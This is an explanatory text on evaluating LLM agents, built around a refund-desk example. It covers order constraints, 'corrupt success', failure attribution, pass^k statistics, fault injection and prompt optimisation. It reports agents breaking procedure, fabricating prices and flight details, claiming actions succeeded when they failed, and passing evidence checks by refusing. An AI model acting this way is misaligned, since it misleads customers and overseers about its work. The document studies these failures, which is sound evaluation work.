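If the agent refunds Maria Lind's kettle without verifying her identity, a grader that checks only the refunds table will still pass the run. To catch the mistake, the grader also has to examine the tool calls. The hard part is rejecting this run without also rejecting good runs in which the agent took unexpected steps.

### Three kinds of check

The strictest check requires the agent to make the same tool calls as the reference solution, in the same order. A looser one lists calls that must appear and calls that must not, such as a refund of more than $100. An order constraint covers only the steps whose order matters. For example, the shop could require a successful identity check before any refund.

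| What the agent did | Exact sequence | Required calls | Verify before refund | Right verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the reference solution | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Followed it, but looked up the order twice | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Refunded without verifying | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Refunded first, then verified | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Verified, then gave up | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

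Exact matching rejects a good run because the agent made a harmless second lookup. The list of required calls accepts a run in which the agent checked identity only after issuing the refund. The order constraint accepts the run in which the agent gave up, because an agent that never issues a refund can't issue one too early. The database check rejects that run, so the order constraint and the database check together give the right verdict on all five runs.

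Developers can write order constraints in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) has a formula for "refund only after a policy check", which for the shop would become:

(¬refund U verify) ∨ G ¬refund

¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and G means "always". The agent must not refund until it has verified, or must never refund. A filter that looks at each call separately can't enforce this, because every call in the bad run would be legitimate in a different order.

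The formula covers only the calls, not their results, so a failed identity check would still satisfy it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines a "before" rule that can also set conditions on a call's inputs and outputs. The shop could use it to require that the identity check returned a match for the customer who placed the order. The paper distinguishes this from a "sequence" rule, which requires both calls to happen. A sequence rule would be wrong for the $140 order, because the agent should not issue a refund there.

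### Successes that break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term *corrupt success* for a run that reaches the correct final state through violations of the procedure. They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four trials of each task. GPT-5 then judged each transcript on six conditions. The agent had to:

- follow the policy in its actions;
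- describe the policy correctly;
- report data from its tools correctly;
- do what it said it was doing;
- respect the customer's stated wishes;
- answer the customer's questions.

A run still counted as a success only if it met all six. The table shows the effect on the success rate and on pass^4, the probability that all four trials succeed.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | With the six conditions | pass^4 | With the six conditions |
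| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the tasks. The conditions also changed the ranking. Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the retail tasks before the conditions were applied, but lower afterwards.

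Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks. Actions that broke the policy made up only 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model, and most of the others were false statements. Mistral, for example, made up prices and flight details. Telling a customer the wrong price is a real failure, but a developer would fix it differently from a skipped identity check.

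The manual review confirmed about 94% to 95% of the judge's findings. It covered only runs that the judge had flagged, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents. Under the six conditions, all violations count equally, so a single misstatement about the policy disqualifies a run just as an unauthorized payment does.

### Successes after calls that could not run

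An agent can also reach the right result after attempting calls that could not work, such as one with an order number that doesn't exist. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each run gets before the first such call. A prefix, meaning the run up to some step, is *executable* if every call in it uses an available tool, has arguments of the right form, refers only to values the agent already has, and is possible in the current state of the environment. A program checks these conditions without an LLM judge.

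They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, each in four agent designs. They used 200 tasks from BFCL, which tests function calls over several turns; 200 from ToolSandbox, whose tools depend on a changing state; and 164 from the retail and airline parts of τ³-bench.

In one design, the agent wrote a plan and followed it without checking it first. With GPT-5.4, this agent succeeded on 94% of the BFCL tasks, but every call was executable in only 47% of its runs. When a language model checked the plan before the agent acted, the success rate stayed at 94% and the share of fully executable runs rose to 94%.

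Llama 4 Maverick gave the most extreme result. Following an unchecked plan, it completed only 10 of 200 BFCL runs without an invalid call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 recovered and succeeded as well. The overall success rate combines the two groups:

success rate = q × s + (1 − q) × r

The overall success rate is qs + (1 − q)r, where q is the share of runs with no invalid call, s is the success rate among those runs, and r is the success rate among the rest. For Llama, this gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.726 = 0.74. If runs with an invalid call counted as failures, Llama's success rate would fall from 74% to 5%.

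That rule would often be too harsh. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to delete a contact, gets an error, looks up the identifier it needs and then succeeds. The failed call took a little time and did no damage. Executability also doesn't show whether the agent followed the policy. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, the refund tool accepts orders that nobody has checked for eligibility, as a real payment service would. An unverified refund to Lind would be fully executable.

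The measure is more useful for finding waste and fragile plans than for deciding which runs passed. Even for finding these problems, the benefit of checking plans depended on the environment. Rezaeian and colleagues found no consistent improvement on τ³-bench, perhaps because a customer's replies can make a plan outdated.

### Which steps belong to the task

Anthropic's engineers warn against requiring a specific sequence of tool calls. They found such tests too rigid and usually prefer to grade what the agent produced. *DynSTEER* (2026) makes the same objection to evaluators that compare every run with a single reference path. But Elkoussy and Perez (2026) argue in *AgentLTL* that the procedure is sometimes part of a correct answer. Their example is a medical agent that skips a required check for contraindications, and so has not done the job correctly even if its recommendation turns out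 to be right.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic's own sketch of a refund test requires a call to `verify_identity`, though not at any particular point. To choose which steps to require, an evaluator can ask whether the shop would object if the agent skipped a step but still got the right result. The shop would object to a skipped identity check, because it was only luck that the caller was Lind, but it wouldn't mind whether the agent looked up the order once or twice.

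An evaluation can test some procedures by checking only the results. If the caller in another task is an impostor, an agent that skips the identity check will issue a refund it should have refused. But an agent that skips the check only when a caller sounds trustworthy could pass that task and still put real customers at risk.

Mohammadi's support desk allows a small test of whether order constraints can catch faulty runs without flagging correct ones. Its checker has eight rules, including one that requires a successful eligibility check before a refund. The rules caught all 50 runs with a missing eligibility check and flagged none of 100 correct runs. Mohammadi then added a rule that required the reference order of calls. It also raised no false alarms on the correct runs, but those runs came from the same script as the rule.

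The results changed when a language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, handled 60 cases. The original rules accepted 47 of its runs, but the rule requiring the reference order rejected 27 of those. Most of the 27 had passed a case to staff more than once, and 17 had passed a case on without checking eligibility. A looser version of the order rule, which allowed extra calls, still rejected those 17. The desk's written procedure requires the eligibility check before any money moves, and passing a case to staff moves no money, so the original rules were right not to reject those runs for skipping the check.

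Order constraints can therefore enforce a necessary step without dictating the whole route. But nobody graded the 47 runs by hand, so some may have had faults that the eight rules don't cover. The rules also missed all 50 runs in which Mohammadi had replaced reading the refund policy with a second lookup of the order, because no rule required the agent to read the policy.

The source of the constraints also matters. Elkoussy and Perez generated theirs automatically from one correct run of each task, using simple arithmetic tools. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the right final answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Some agents appear to have grouped calls that the reference run made one at a time, which might be harmless in a real system. Rules copied from a reference run can be as rigid as exact matching, so the shop should derive its rules from its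 policy. Someone who knows the policy well would have to write them, and Elkoussy and Perez didn't study how often such people write faulty rules.

*VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that gather information from several sources, runs the agent's calls again and checks whether the responses contain the necessary information, instead of matching the calls themselves. It separately checks that the agent used no forbidden source. This method suits research tasks, where any route to the facts is acceptable, but it wouldn't detect a refund issued too early.

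### Partial credit

Partial credit separates an agent that nearly finished from one that failed at once. Elkoussy and Perez calculate it from weighted rules:

score = 1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all the rules)

Suppose the shop gives equal weight to verifying the customer, finding the order, issuing the refund and sending the confirmation. An agent that skips only the identity check scores 0.75. An agent that verifies Lind, finds her order and then stops scores 0.50, although it has done nothing dangerous. Tripling the weight of the identity check would put the second agent ahead, 0.67 to 0.50, but the unsafe agent would still get half the credit.

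A better solution is to keep essential rules out of the average. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, reports progress towards the goal separately from safety. It classifies each run as successful, safe but incomplete, or unsafe. The shop could do the same, so that good work elsewhere would not make up for an unverified refund.

The average score can also rise while fewer customers get their refunds. Suppose one version of the agent completes 60 of 100 refunds and fails immediately on the rest, while another completes 50 and gets halfway through the other 50. With partial credit, the first averages 0.60 and the second 0.75. The shop should therefore report the share of completed refunds alongside any partial score.

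An agent can pass rules that only forbid mistakes by doing nothing. In another experiment, Elkoussy and Perez required every file path, name and number in an agent's answer to appear in the output of its tools. A refusal passes because it contains nothing to check. Telling agents to use only evidence they had retrieved increased the number of answers that passed, but for the larger models most of the additional passes were refusals.

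### Where a run went wrong

When a run fails, developers also need to know which step to fix. Suppose an agent looks up order 4471 instead of 4417, then refunds the wrong order and confirms the refund. The step to fix is the lookup, even though the damage first appears at the refund. Researchers call the search for the step that caused a failure *failure attribution*.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a *decisive error* as a step whose correction would have rescued the run, if the agent had continued from there. Several steps can qualify. Correcting either the lookup or the refund would have saved this run, so the definition picks the earlier one:

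i* = the smallest i for which correcting step i makes the run succeed

Trying every possible correction takes a lot of work, so people and LLM judges usually decide by reading the transcript. Researchers also differ in what they label. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares several of the datasets in the table. *DCFA* (2026) and Elkoussy and Perez describe some of the labelling schemes.

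| Dataset | Runs | What the labels record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When | 184 | The responsible agent and the decisive step |
| TRAIL | 148 | Every error and its type |
| AgentErrorBench | 200 | Errors that set off further errors |
| MP-Bench | 289 | Several steps per run |
| MAST | More than 1,600 | Which of 14 kinds of failure occurred |

A developer who wants to repair one run needs to know which step went wrong. Counts of each kind of failure, as in MAST, are more useful for deciding which problem to work on first. Accuracy figures from different schemes aren't comparable, because finding every error in a run is a different task from picking out a single error.

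### How often models find the step

The simplest method, from 2025, gives a model the whole transcript and asks which agent and step caused the failure. Another method shows the model the transcript one step at a time and, according to *Who Broke the System?* (2026), stops when the model decides it has reached the decisive error. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran these and other methods with current models, so older and newer methods can be compared directly. The table gives its results with GLM-5.3-Flash. The failed runs in LongRCA are much longer than those in Who&When.

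| Method | Right agent, Who&When | Right step, Who&When | Right step, LongRCA | Tokens per LongRCA run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole transcript at once (2025) | 61% | 10% | 1% | 52,000 |
| A2P (2025) | 62% | 41% | 16% | 53,000 |
| ECHO (2025) | 54% | 44% | 17% | 338,000 |
| CoLFA (2026) | 66% | 47% | 24% | 22,000 |

A2P asks the model to suggest a cause, propose the smallest correction and predict whether the run would then succeed. That alone raised accuracy on Who&When from 10% to 41%. CoLFA traces steps backwards from the final result by following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or names that recur. It then shows the model those steps in detail, with a short overview of the rest.

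A stronger model made a large difference only to the simplest method. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the whole-transcript prompt found the right step in 28% of the Who&When runs, while CoLFA stayed at about 46%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from prompting other models directly. On the longer Who&When runs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36%. The paper's percentages imply that there were only 28 of these runs, so one run changes the result by almost four points.

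Length explains only part of the drop on LongRCA, because Luo and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to each task on Who&When but not on LongRCA. People also often disagree about which step was decisive, so the labels are uncertain. Even so, CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash came within five steps of the labelled error in only 36% of the LongRCA runs, so a developer would usually still need to read much of the transcript.

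Luo and colleagues did not test whether correcting the steps they found would repair the runs. DoVer, one of the methods that Qi and colleagues review, treats the suggested step as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the step and replaying the run. The shop could correct the order number in the failed lookup, let the agent continue from there several times, and count the correct refunds. It should also repeat the lookup the same number of times without the correction, because the agent might get the number right on another attempt anyway.

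## Repeated runs, injected faults and reliability

An agent that looks up the wrong order in one trial may look up the right one in the next, with the same prompt, tools and database. A single trial of Maria Lind's refund can show that the agent can succeed or that it can fail, but not how often it does either. Developers have to repeat the trial to find out, and they can need hundreds of repeats to tell two similar versions of an agent apart.

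### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same input always gives the same output.

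Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task often give different results. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other users' requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one ranks higher. Tools, simulated customers and infrastructure faults also add variation.

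One different token changes the context for every token the model generates afterwards. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same agent at temperature 0, both asked to change part of the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its edit where it broke the code, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

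To see how much this matters for scores, they ran three models in two agent harnesses, each at two temperatures, ten times through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials. Each agent's best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, so a gain of two or three points reported from a single run may be due to chance. Temperature 0 delayed the first difference between runs (for one agent, from the 5th token to the 56th in a typical pair) but didn't make the scores more consistent. It also cut one agent's score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so results measured at temperature 0 may not apply to an agent deployed at another setting.

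All three models have downloadable weights and are far from the strongest available now. Newer results suggest that better models are often steadier, though not always. *EvoWeb* (2026) tested coding agents on web applications and graded them from 0 to 1. The standard deviation over three full runs was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5, about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.043 for the small GPT 5.6 Luna. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) had agents extract facts from technical datasheets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got all 25 items right in every repeat, while Qwen3.6-27B got 23, then 19, then 15.

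The average score can stay steady across runs while results on individual tasks change, because tasks that flip from fail to pass offset tasks that flip the other way. For Claude Opus 5.5 on the engineering problems of *PLE* (2026), the standard deviation of the average score was only 0.3 to 1.8 points, depending on the harness, but results on individual tasks varied far more. Some of the variation may come from the grader. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.21 points when GPT-5.4 repeated the whole test, and 0.95 points when the LLM judge regraded a fixed set of GPT-5.4's runs.

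### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose the shop runs one task n times and the agent succeeds c times. The usual estimates of pass@k (at least one success in k trials) and pass^k (k successes in k trials) are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose a group of k trials from n. The first formula gives the share of these groups that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share in which every trial succeeded.

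If the agent refunds Lind correctly in 8 of 10 trials, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three trials contain only successes, so pass^3 is 47%. With only two failures, every group of three includes a success, so pass@3 is 100%. Cubing the 80% success rate would give 51% for pass^3. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average because it in effect lets the same recorded success count more than once.

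A perfect record doesn't prove that an agent is perfectly reliable. An agent that succeeds 86% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 trials in a row.

To get pass^k for a whole suite, developers have to calculate it for each task and then average the results. Suppose a suite has two tasks, one that the agent always passes and one that it passes half the time. Their pass^3 scores are 100% and 12.5%, so the suite's pass^3 is 56%. Cubing the average success rate of 75% gives only 42%, because that treats the agent as equally likely to fail either task, when it only fails the second.

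On real suites the gap can be very large. The table compares two of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents with three models from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). Li, Ko and colleagues ran 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each.

| Model | k | Average success | pass^k | Average to the power k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
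| DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | Almost 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | Almost 0 |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 trials on nearly half of the tasks (pass^20). Kimi-K3 was 9 points behind on average success but 30 points behind on pass^20. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but could rarely be relied on to solve them. DeepSWE-preview shows the same pattern over five trials, solving 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5).

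The right metric depends on what happens after a failure. If a coding agent can try five times and a test suite picks out the attempt that works, pass@5 describes its performance fairly. The refund agent can't safely retry, because a failed attempt may already have sent money. Lind gets one attempt, so her chance is the plain success rate, and pass^20 is the chance that 20 customers with her exact problem would all get what they were owed. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a pass^20 of only 36%.

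The two measures also help explain why a model improved. When Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), its average success rate rose clearly, but its pass@5 and pass@20 did not. The training seems to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve new ones.

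### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the shop's agent succeeds 80% of the time and the developers hope that a new prompt raises this to 85%. The standard calculation for the number of independent trials per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions would appear to differ in one comparison out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means the test will detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.85, n is 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 trials per version.

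The required number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

| True change | Independent trials per version |
| --- | --- |
| 80% to 90% | About 200 |
| 80% to 85% | About 900 |
| 80% to 82% | About 6,000 |
| 80% to 81% | About 24,600 |

Bjarnason and colleagues do the same calculation with complete runs of their 500 tasks. At the typical spread they measured, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs, or 18,000 trials per agent.

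Pairing can reduce the number. If both versions attempt the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores, and comparing the versions task by task removes its effect. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks on which the versions agree. If a is the number of tasks that only the new version passed and b the number that only the old version passed, the test calculates:

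χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the shop runs 200 tasks once with each version and the score rises from 80% to 85%, a net gain of 10 tasks. If the new version fixed 14 tasks and broke 4, χ² is 81/18, or 4.5, and the gain is significant. If it fixed 30 and broke 20, the scores are the same, but χ² is 81/50, or 1.6, and the gain could easily be luck.

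In the first case the versions disagreed on 9% of tasks, and at that rate the shop would need about 275 tasks for 80% power, instead of 900. But the typical spread in Bjarnason and colleagues' data implies that two runs of the same unchanged agent get different verdicts on a little over a fifth of tasks. With that much disagreement, the shop would still need about 700 tasks. Running each task several times and comparing the averages removes some of this noise.

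A paired comparison also shows declines on individual tasks that an average hides. In the banking part of Li and colleagues' benchmark, training raised the Qwen model's success rate from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the observed rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Milletarì and Kundu found a statistically significant change, up or down, on 46 tasks. Chance alone would produce about five such results in 104 tests, so a developer should rerun a task that seems to have got worse before trying to fix it.

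### More tasks or more trials

The figure of 900 assumes independent trials, and 20 trials of one task are not independent evidence about refunds in general. If the task happens to be easy, all 20 will probably succeed. Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty of an average score into two parts:

variance = B / M + W / (M × N)

M is the number of tasks, and N is the number of trials per task. B measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and W measures how much results vary when the agent repeats the same task. Increasing N shrinks only the part that depends on W.

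In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 trials each, treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct standard error for generalizing to a broader population of tasks was 7.3 points.

The balance between B and W has a name, the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC:

ICC = B / (B + W)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in single-trial results that comes from differences between tasks. At an ICC of 1, each task either always passes or always fails. At 0, every task has the same chance of success, and luck determines which ones pass in a given run. Suppose the shop's agent succeeds 80% of the time with an ICC of 0.6, and the shop can run 900 trials.

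| How the shop spends 900 trials | Standard error, refunds in general | Standard error, these tasks only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 tasks, 1 trial each | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 180 tasks, 5 trials each | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 45 tasks, 20 trials each | 4.7 points | 0.8 points |

For a general estimate, new tasks are therefore better than more trials, as Mustahsan and colleagues also conclude, but the tasks have to be substantially different. Ten versions of the kettle refund with different products and prices are closer to one task than to ten, so developers should count such versions as a single cluster when they calculate the error.

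Running more trials is better than adding tasks when the shop wants to know about particular tasks, such as which are unstable, or wants pass^k, which needs at least k trials of each task. It is also the only option once the tasks run out. A new trial takes a little computing time, whereas somebody has to write, check and maintain a new task.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) with up to 64 trials per question on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. On the hardest questions, an agent based on GPT-4o had 6.6% accuracy and an ICC of 0.30, while one based on GPT-5 had 44.2% accuracy and an ICC of 0.63. They recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises.

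That advice can mislead, because the ICC depends on the tasks as well as the agent. An agent that always passes half of its tasks and always fails the rest has an ICC of 1. If the developers improve it until it passes every task 95% of the time, the ICC falls to 0, although customers would prefer the improved agent. The ICC is more useful for planning how many runs to average. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies it to differences between set-ups instead of tasks. Only 39% of the variation in single-run scores reflected real differences between the set-ups. By the usual formula, evaluators would need to average seven runs per set-up for real differences to account for 80% of the variation.

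### Four kinds of reliability

Success rates leave out much of what people mean by a reliable agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four broader properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve measures for them.

| Property | How they test it | Main formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate |
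| Robustness | Change the wording, the data format or the behaviour of the tools | Accuracy with the change / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is its confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | Have an LLM judge look for broken rules | 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity) |

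The consistency formula gives 1 to a task that the agent passes five times out of five, 0.36 for four passes and 0.04 for three. It also gives 1 for five failures, because it is meant to measure reliability separately from ability. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because the shop can send those requests to its staff. With five runs, the lowest possible score is 0.04, and an agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would score about 0.2 on average.

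Consistency also covers the agent's actions and its use of resources. One metric compares the kinds of actions the agent takes in each run, another compares their order, and a third measures how much cost and time vary.

For the robustness tests, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times, keeping the meaning but imitating real users' typos, abbreviations and missing words. A request to book a flight after 11 AM might become "flight @ 11am or later pls". To change the environment, the software renamed fields, wrote "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00" or put the response inside another layer of data. It also intercepted calls to the tools and simulated a fault with a probability of 20%. Three quarters of these faults were timeouts, server errors or messages that the agent had made too many requests.

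The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others in which earlier researchers had found errors. Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Even the newest models were often inconsistent. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways. Sensitivity to wording differed widely between models and hurt performance more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. An agent that misreads an airline request still makes one of a few possible tool calls, whereas on GAIA a misreading can lead it to an entirely different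 search.

Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but their confidence did not reliably show which runs had failed. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A shop that used such scores to send low-confidence refunds to a person would gain little. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

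### What goes into the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency and robustness are each the average of three parts, so getting the same result each time counts for one ninth of the total. Using the same amount of computing each time counts just as much, a weighting few shops would choose. The score also falls if an agent reaches the right result by a different route each time, which may be harmless when handling a refund. The researchers acknowledge that the weights are a matter of judgment, and suggest dropping measures that don't suit a particular use.

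The weights also affect the headline result. Robustness to faults and robustness to format changes together make up two ninths of the score, and both were already close to their maximum for most models. They had little room to improve, so including them in the average explains some of the slow progress in overall reliability.

They keep safety out of the average, much as the shop should keep essential rules out of partial credit, so that good consistency can't make up for rare disasters. But their safety score is also an average. Low-severity violations have a weight of 0.25 and high-severity ones a weight of 1, so an agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of runs gets 0.99, the same score as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. The shop should therefore count serious violations directly. It also needs many runs to find them, since a failure that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37%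 chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

### Making the tools fail

Deliberately breaking parts of a working system is an established practice in software engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to agents and traces it to Netflix, whose engineers caused failures in their live service to check that it would keep running.

The near-perfect fault scores in Rabanser and colleagues' study may be partly due to mild faults. According to their published pseudocode, the fault-simulating software starts a fault in 20% of calls, but it then retries the call itself up to three times before returning an error to the agent. The retries have a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time, and only about 2% of all calls would return an error to the agent.

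*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested much harsher faults. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected 57,240 discussions from the public bug trackers of MCP tools, used a language model to classify the failures described there, and injected faults in the same proportions. About 91% of the injected faults were permanent, meaning the tool kept failing however often the agent called it. Across 25 tasks, the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. The larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120B, did not keep a greater share of its normal score than gpt-oss-20B.

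Neither study gives a normal failure rate. People rarely file a bug report about a timeout that goes away by itself, so bug trackers overstate the share of permanent faults, as Iannillo and colleagues recognise. They also tested only two models, neither among the strongest. A test with injected faults also needs its own rule for success, because no agent can complete a task when a necessary tool is permanently broken. If the shop's payment service is down, the right result for Lind is an empty refunds table, an honest explanation and a transfer to staff, and the usual rule would penalise the agent for this.

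The kind of fault matters as much as its persistence. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents with twelve types of injected fault. The agents handled failed tool calls correctly about nine times in ten, but coped with bad data less than half the time. An agent that receives an error message can see that something is wrong. If `get_order` returns $640 for a $64 kettle, the agent can detect the error only by noticing that the price is odd or comparing it with another source.

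Agents also struggle with errors that nobody planted. Li and colleagues classified an average of 80% of the failed runs in their business tasks, and 96% of Claude Opus 5's, as failures to recover from a tool error, an unsuccessful lookup or an unmet condition. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked.

The shop should choose faults that match its own systems. Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, the operating conditions it covers and supporting evidence. "The agent is 95% reliable" lacks all three. The shop could supply them by reporting that in 900 test refunds, with the payment service timing out on 2% of calls, the agent paid the wrong amount or the wrong person twice. This evidence no longer applies once the shop changes the agent's configuration.

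### What repeated testing costs

Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 trials used 25.6 billion tokens, or about 430,000 per trial, and the two models they hosted themselves took about 3,500 hours of GPU time. Stronger agents on longer tasks cost more. One attempt at a *PLE* task by Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code costs about $17 and takes an hour on average. At that price, the 900 trials needed to tell 80% from 85% would cost over $15,000 for each version. A refund conversation is far shorter and cheaper, but Rabanser and colleagues' method requires at least 12 trials per task: five ordinary runs, five with reworded instructions, and at least one each with faults and with altered formats.

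Large declines take few trials to detect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes fewer than 80 per version, so a small suite run after every change will reveal serious damage. The shop can save its large comparisons for decisions that depend on a difference of a few percentage points, such as whether to pay for a more expensive model.

Even a small regression suite needs a rule for chance failures. If an agent passes each of 50 tasks 98% of the time, a run with one trial per task will contain at least one failure about 64% of the time, even if the agent hasn't changed. When a task fails, the developers can run it another 10 or 20 times on both the old and new versions. If only the new version fails repeatedly, the change probably caused the failure. If both fail occasionally, the fault predates the change, and users may already have encountered it.

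## Tuning prompts against a fixed set of tests

Repeated trials can show whether one edit to an agent's prompt helped, but developers usually make many edits and test each one on the same tasks. The more versions they try, the more the best score tends to overstate how well that version will do with real customers.

### The loop by hand

Suppose the shop has 50 tasks and its agent passes 30. A developer reads the 20 failed transcripts. In six of them, the agent issued a refund because the customer had mentioned an email address, without calling `verify_identity`. The developer adds a sentence to the prompt that an email address counts as proof of identity only after the tool returns a match, then reruns all 50 tasks. The developer keeps the new prompt if the score rises, or restores the old one and tries something else if it falls.

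Automated optimisers follow the same loop, but a language model reads the failures and writes the edits.

### One optimiser, step by step

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that later researchers often use as a point of comparison. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. A developer gives GEPA a starting prompt, some tasks, a grader and a limit on the number of runs. GEPA divides the tasks into a feedback set, whose transcripts the language model will read, and a validation set, which serves only for scoring. It scores the starting prompt on the validation set and then repeats five steps:

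1. Choose one of the prompts kept so far.
2. Run the agent with that prompt on a few feedback tasks, perhaps three.
3. Give a language model the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback from the grader, such as an error message or a failed rubric item. The model works out in words what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks, and discard it if the average score has not risen.
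5. Otherwise, keep the new prompt and score it on the whole validation set.

When GEPA has used up its runs, it returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. If the agent has several prompts, GEPA edits them in turn.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to the first step. For each validation task, GEPA records which prompts score best. It drops any prompt that another one dominates and picks one of the rest at random to edit, favouring those that score best on more tasks. At the shop, a prompt that was mediocre overall would be kept if it were the only one that handled impostors correctly. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average test score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the top-scoring prompt.

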